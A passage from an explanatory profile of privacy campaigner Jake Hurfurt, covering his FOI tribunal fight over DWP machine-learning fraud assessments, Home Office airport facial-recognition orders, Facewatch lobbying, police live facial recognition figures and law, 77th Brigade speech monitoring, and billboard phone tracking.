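Hurfurt was already seeking documents about these models before the date the DWP gives for the Advances model's launch. On 5 April 2022 he asked for every current data protection impact assessment that covered profiling, machine learning or AI in the DWP's Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, the unit that looks for fraud and error. The department refused on 5 May under section 31, the law enforcement exemption, and upheld the refusal on internal review.

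Hurfurt complained to the Information Commissioner, who sent a case worker to read the documents and discuss what the DWP could release. On 20 February 2023, more than ten months after the request, the department sent him redacted versions. The Commissioner ruled on 13 March that the department had released the documents too late but that section 31 justified the remaining redactions, according to the ICO's summary, *Department for Work and Pensions* (2023). Hurfurt appealed on 14 April.

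The First-tier Tribunal heard *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) in London on 29 and 30 May 2024. Hurfurt represented himself, while the Commissioner and the DWP each had a barrister. He accepted that cyber security details and staff names should stay secret, and disputed only how far the other redactions went. He had to argue from principle because he could not see the redacted text.

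Part of the hearing took place without Hurfurt so that witnesses could discuss the redacted text. The Commissioner opposed his appeal, but in that session the Commissioner's barrister pressed a DWP witness, Mr Boundy, on the redacted lists of risks. Boundy agreed that risks to the department's systems were different from risks to the people whose data it held. The morning after this questioning, the DWP offered to release more of the material on data protection risks. Through the appeal, Hurfurt eventually received risk scores from all five assessments and extra text from three.

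He then waited 21 months for a decision. Judge Lynn Griffin apologised for the delay and attributed it to a long period of ill health and other judicial work. The tribunal dismissed the appeal on 3 March 2026 ([2026] UKFTT 326).

The tribunal found a real and significant risk that criminals would use the remaining information, alone or combined with other sources, to commit fraud. For example, someone who knows which benefits the DWP is watching can target another one. The tribunal accepted the public interest in knowing how the department used machine learning. But most of the text still hidden did not concern automated decisions or bias, so releasing it would have done little to inform public debate about that use.

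This was a clear defeat for Hurfurt, but the First-tier Tribunal also criticised the DWP. It found that the department had filled the impact assessments with material that did not belong in them and had confused risks to people's data with risks to its own systems. The department's published notice on how it used personal data was inadequate, which strengthened the case for disclosure. The tribunal also did not give significant weight to the department's opinion about the danger of disclosure. The DWP had supplied reports of two large benefit frauds, one worth £53.9 million, but the criminals had used stolen identities or fake documents, and nothing suggested that they had exploited inside knowledge of its data systems.

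Those frauds also weaken an argument against secrecy that Amnesty International made at about the time of *Suspicion by Design*. Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny* reported Amnesty's argument that people cannot change characteristics such as race or disability to cheat a model. This is true of real claimants, but someone who invents a claimant can choose whatever details attract the least suspicion.

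The law required the tribunal to judge the public interest as of 5 May 2022, the date of the DWP's refusal, so the disparities the department published in 2025 could not help Hurfurt's case. The judgment sets no precedent for a new request, and it rests on section 31 alone, not on the national security argument that he said the department had raised.

Hurfurt brought the case, and the tribunal added the DWP as a respondent. The department fought to keep the redactions. Big Brother Watch's *Welfare Data Watch* gets the sequence wrong when it lists among its key findings that the DWP "went to court" to stop the public learning how the model might endanger personal data. The organisation's online feature is more accurate: "We took the DWP to court".

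### What other requesters received

Other people had similar difficulties with their requests. Currie and Spring collected 51 requests from WhatDoTheyKnow. Twelve were made between July 2022 and February 2023, when the Advances model first attracted attention, and none of those twelve got a full answer. Requests for a named document tended to be more successful than general questions about AI.

The department was also inconsistent in what it released. It wrote a fairness analysis of the Advances model in February 2024 and refused two requests for it, then gave a somewhat redacted copy to someone else that August. While Hurfurt was waiting for his hearing, another requester complained to the Commissioner and received a much less redacted version of one of the assessments in Hurfurt's case. A release under FOI law counts as a release to the whole world, so it should not have mattered who was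 asking.

The study supports Hurfurt's account of DWP secrecy, but it is not fully independent of him. Currie and Spring thank him for his "ongoing support", and *Suspicion by Design* relies heavily on their work.

They recommended that the DWP publish such documents through the government's register of algorithmic tools, so that people would not have to request them one by one. In December 2025 the department added an entry for the Advances model, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The department withheld 17 fields under section 31, including the number of requests the model scores and the model's technical name. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, pointed out to Trendall that the register has no equivalent of the complaint and appeal that Hurfurt used. Departments can apply the same exemptions there, and no one has a right to challenge them.

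## Public records on facial recognition, monitoring of speech and phone tracking

The Home Office relied unsuccessfully on the same law enforcement exemption that kept the last of the DWP's redactions in place. In December 2024 the Information Commissioner ordered it to release two notices that make airports check the faces of domestic passengers. Big Brother Watch credits Hurfurt with uncovering this order. It also lists his work on a minister's lobbying for a surveillance company, official monitoring of political speech, and phone tracking in advertising.

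### The airport notices

Some UK airports let domestic and international passengers wait in the same departure lounge. An international passenger changing planes there could swap boarding passes with a domestic passenger and fly on within the UK without going through passport control. To prevent this, the Home Office ordered airports to photograph domestic passengers when they enter the lounge and again before they board, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office, police body resist biometrics transparency*. Software checks that both photographs show the same person. This is a narrower use of facial recognition than a police camera in a shopping street, because it compares passengers with their own earlier photographs rather than a watchlist.

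The request for the notices dates from 31 January 2024. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) does not name the requester, but Biometric Update identifies the complainant as Big Brother Watch. After the requester narrowed the request to Gatwick and Manchester, the Home Office refused it, arguing that people who knew about the control areas and biometric systems could change their behaviour and so have a better chance of entering the country unimpeded.

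The Commissioner read both notices and rejected the argument. Gatwick already described its checks online and referred to its notice there. Manchester did not, but its notice was generic and disclosed no measures beyond those already known at other airports. The Commissioner found no credible evidence that releasing it would help anyone evade controls. Because the exemption did not apply, he did not need to weigh the public interest.

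Big Brother Watch calls the order "decades-old" and "secret". Biometric Update dates the requirement to the Labour government that left office in 2010, which makes it at least 15 years old. The order's existence was public, though its text was secret. Gatwick Airport tells passengers on its *Biometric ID* page that it acts under a "published order" of the Home Office. That wording is odd, given how long the department fought to avoid publishing the order.

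The Home Office defended the checks themselves, saying they stop passengers from bypassing border control. Madeline Stone, senior advocacy officer at Big Brother Watch, objected that tens of millions of passengers had "no choice" about the scan. The notices support her claim and also show that the scan had a specific purpose.

### The minister and Facewatch

Facewatch sells live facial recognition to shops, which use it to spot people on a watchlist of suspected offenders. In early 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office was investigating the company. In March Chris Philp, then the policing minister, met Facewatch representatives.

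Big Brother Watch obtained the minutes through an FOI request and publicised them that July in *Serious questions for Home Office Ministers over facial recognition lobbying* (2023). The Independent reported that, under the agreed action plan, officials would draft a letter to the regulator about the effects of retail crime, and Philp would consider a speech on the benefits of facial recognition. According to the minutes, Philp also said the regulator was independent and that he could not try to change its rulings.

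Emails that came out in September are hard to reconcile with that remark. A senior Home Office official had told the regulator that Philp would write to the Commissioner if the investigation did not end well for Facewatch. The official could "head that off" if a favourable outcome was imminent, but otherwise the letter would "take its course", according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office accused of lobbying for Facewatch*. The regulator closed the investigation on 31 March, some weeks after this warning, and required no further action. It said it was satisfied that Facewatch had a legitimate purpose in detecting and preventing crime.

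The emails show that the Home Office put pressure on an independent regulator during an investigation. Mark Johnson, then the group's advocacy manager, said they raised "serious questions" about whether this pressure explained the regulator's leniency, and contrasted the outcome with multi-million-pound fines elsewhere in Europe (Big Brother Watch, 2023). The timing makes that a reasonable question, but the emails do not show that the pressure affected the decision.

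Johnson spoke for the group on both occasions. Hurfurt is connected through his staff profile, which credits him with catching "ministers lobbying independent regulators on behalf of private surveillance companies", although the Facewatch documents concern one minister, one regulator and one company.

### The argument over live facial recognition

Hurfurt told the New York Times in September 2025 that Britain had deployed facial recognition far more than other democracies. "There has to be limits," he said, pointing to the European Union's recent law restricting its use. Deccan Herald reprinted the article as *Has Britain gone too far with its digital controls?* A summary on Big Brother Watch's website, *Live facial recognition expanding at an unprecedented scale in the UK* (2025), calls British use "expansive and draconian", but the article did not attribute those words to Hurfurt.

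Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that UK police scanned 8.6 million faces in a year, up from 4.7 million the year before. Gavin Stephens, chair of the National Police Chiefs' Council, asked the New York Times why police wouldn't use facial recognition to find people wanted for serious offences who were a risk to the public. He said the authorities did not store the faces of innocent people.

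The Metropolitan Police has the most detailed figures. According to *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), its cameras led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, and over a quarter of those arrested were involved in violence against women and girls. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, in which the software matched a passer-by to someone else on the watchlist. That is about one false alert for every 300,000 faces scanned, or one for every 96 arrests.

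Eight of the ten errors involved black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. But if the errors had affected passers-by at random, the chance of eight or more involving black people would have been below 5%, unless black people made up about half of everyone scanned. They make up far less than half of London's population, so the Met's claim depends heavily on who walked past the cameras. Ten errors are still too few to measure how large any bias is.

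A deployment with a low error rate can still be of little use. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police on London's railways spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Fixed cameras in Croydon did much better, with 173 arrests in six months from over 470,000 passers-by, or about one for every 2,700 people, according to *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (SC Media, 2026). The Met then planned to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

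The government also credits the Croydon cameras with reducing crime. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office cites a 10.5% fall in overall crime in the area and a 21% fall in offences linked to violence against women and girls, compared with the previous year. Without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, it is impossible to tell how much the cameras contributed.

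Hurfurt's main objection would stand even if the cameras never made a mistake, because the scans he opposed at the May 2026 protests would still be identity checks. Police reply that the checks hardly affect anyone who is not on the list, since the system deletes their biometric data at once. The disagreement is largely about whether a momentary scan that leaves no record is still an intrusion when police scan millions of people.

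### The law on police use

On 21 April 2026, the High Court upheld the Met's policy on live facial recognition, a setback for Hurfurt's call for limits. Hurfurt was not a party to the case, which his director, Silkie Carlo, brought with Shaun Thompson, a community worker. Police had stopped Thompson near London Bridge after the software matched him to a picture of his brother, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

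According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the claimants argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where to put the cameras and whom to look for. Their case was narrower than the public argument, as they accepted that police had the power to use the technology and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. The court rejected their argument. The policy allows the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests that a particular person will be present. Officers must also assess the effect on protest before each deployment.

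The judges also excluded large parts of Carlo's evidence or gave them no weight, because she had acted as an advocate and offered opinion instead of admissible fact. That criticism does not apply to Hurfurt's documents, but it shows that a court may give little weight to a campaign group's interpretation. Big Brother Watch is raising money to appeal, according to its page *Facial recognition fight*.

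On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a specific law to limit police use of facial recognition, along with independent testing for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. Police could use the technology in an area only if they believed wanted people could be present there. The Met's watchlist holds about 17,000 people, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). With a list that long, officers could believe this of almost any busy street in London, so the rule will restrict little unless the law also specifies how much evidence they need.

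In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked which safeguards would be in the statute itself, how the government would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill in Parliament. Eight days later the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced that MPs would examine police technology, including live facial recognition. Meanwhile, the government is paying £11 million to triple the number of camera vans.

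### Monitoring of speech

In January 2023 Big Brother Watch published "Ministry of Truth", a report on government units that monitored social media for false information during the pandemic. The main one was the Counter Disinformation Unit, then part of the culture department. The Army's 77th Brigade, which specialises in information warfare, supported some of the units. Hurfurt later wrote about the investigation and said the group had filed dozens of FOI requests for it.

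According to *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth* (2023), dozens of people in public life also sent subject access requests, which let people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. These were useful because an authority can usually withhold other people's personal data under FOI law. The third source was a whistleblower from the 77th Brigade, who said that troops had monitored the UK population to learn how people viewed the government's handling of the pandemic.

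In December 2023 the group published some of the documents in *RELEASED* (2023), including daily reports on false information that the 77th Brigade wrote for the Cabinet Office. According to Big Brother Watch, these show soldiers tracking arguments made by MPs and the mainstream press, although the stated purpose was to watch for propaganda from hostile states. The group had asked for months of reports, but only a handful seem to have survived, too few to show how often this happened. A second set of files covers requests for military help for the Counter Disinformation Unit.

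The reports are strong evidence against the government's January 2021 statement that members of the brigade "do not, and have never, conducted any kind of action against British citizens". Hurfurt (2024), in *UK Government Used Army "PsyOps" Division To Monitor Citizens*, called this a lie. The statement was misleading at best, since most readers would take it to rule out monitoring. It is harder to establish that it was a lie, because whoever wrote it may not have known what the brigade was doing, or may have thought that reading public posts was not an "action against" anyone.

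Some of the monitoring can also be fairly defended. A government running a vaccination campaign needs to know which false claims are spreading, and it cannot find out without reading what people post, including MPs and journalists. But that is not a reason for soldiers to do the work, or for the public to have to learn about it from FOI requests. A log that includes an MP's criticism of policy is not by itself evidence that anyone tried to suppress the criticism.

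Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which scrutinises the intelligence agencies, had raised a similar concern about weak oversight before the report came out. In December 2022 it complained of an "erosion of oversight" because the government had refused to extend the committee's remit to the Counter Disinformation Unit and other units.

### Phone data and billboards

Hurfurt's part in "The Streets Are Watching", the group's October 2022 report on advertising, is easier to confirm because he was its spokesman. The report describes how companies use phone data to decide what to show on billboards.

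Apps and mobile networks collect data on where people go and what they do on their phones. Companies use this data, including precise GPS locations and the kinds of shops people visit, to sort them into groups such as "18-24-year-old cinema-goers" (Big Brother Watch, 2022). They model which groups pass a billboard and at what times, so an advertiser can buy the screens and hours that reach the group it wants. To measure the result, a company can check how many of the phones that passed a screen later entered the advertiser's shop. Some screens also have cameras with facial detection, which can estimate viewers' age or sex without identifying them.

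Adsquare, a German advertising technology firm and one of the companies in the report, had collected location and behavioural data from at least eight million people, according to *Data Brokers Are Tracking Millions of UK Phones* (2022). In the same piece, Hurfurt called the practice some of the "most intrusive advertising surveillance" Big Brother Watch had seen in the UK.

*Billboards Are Watching*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that much of the evidence came from the companies' own product summaries and case studies. These are good evidence of what a company offers to do with people's data, but weaker evidence of how well the product works or how many advertisers use it, because the company wrote them to win customers.

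The intrusion also differs from that of targeted online advertising, because everyone in front of a billboard sees the same advertisement and the advertiser need not know who they are. The stronger objection is to the earlier step, in which companies build a record of people's movements. Few people who let an app use their location would expect companies to use that data to choose billboard advertisements.

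Hurfurt returned to the subject in December 2025, when the Guardian reported that hundreds of apartment buildings had screens that could monitor how viewers responded to advertisements. He called them "creepy as hell" and said they had no place in people's homes (Big Brother Watch, 2025). His objection is stronger here than for a billboard in the street, because residents can't easily avoid a screen in their own lobby. The government's planned code for private companies may not help residents, since the Home Office has described it as covering businesses that use facial recognition to tackle crime.
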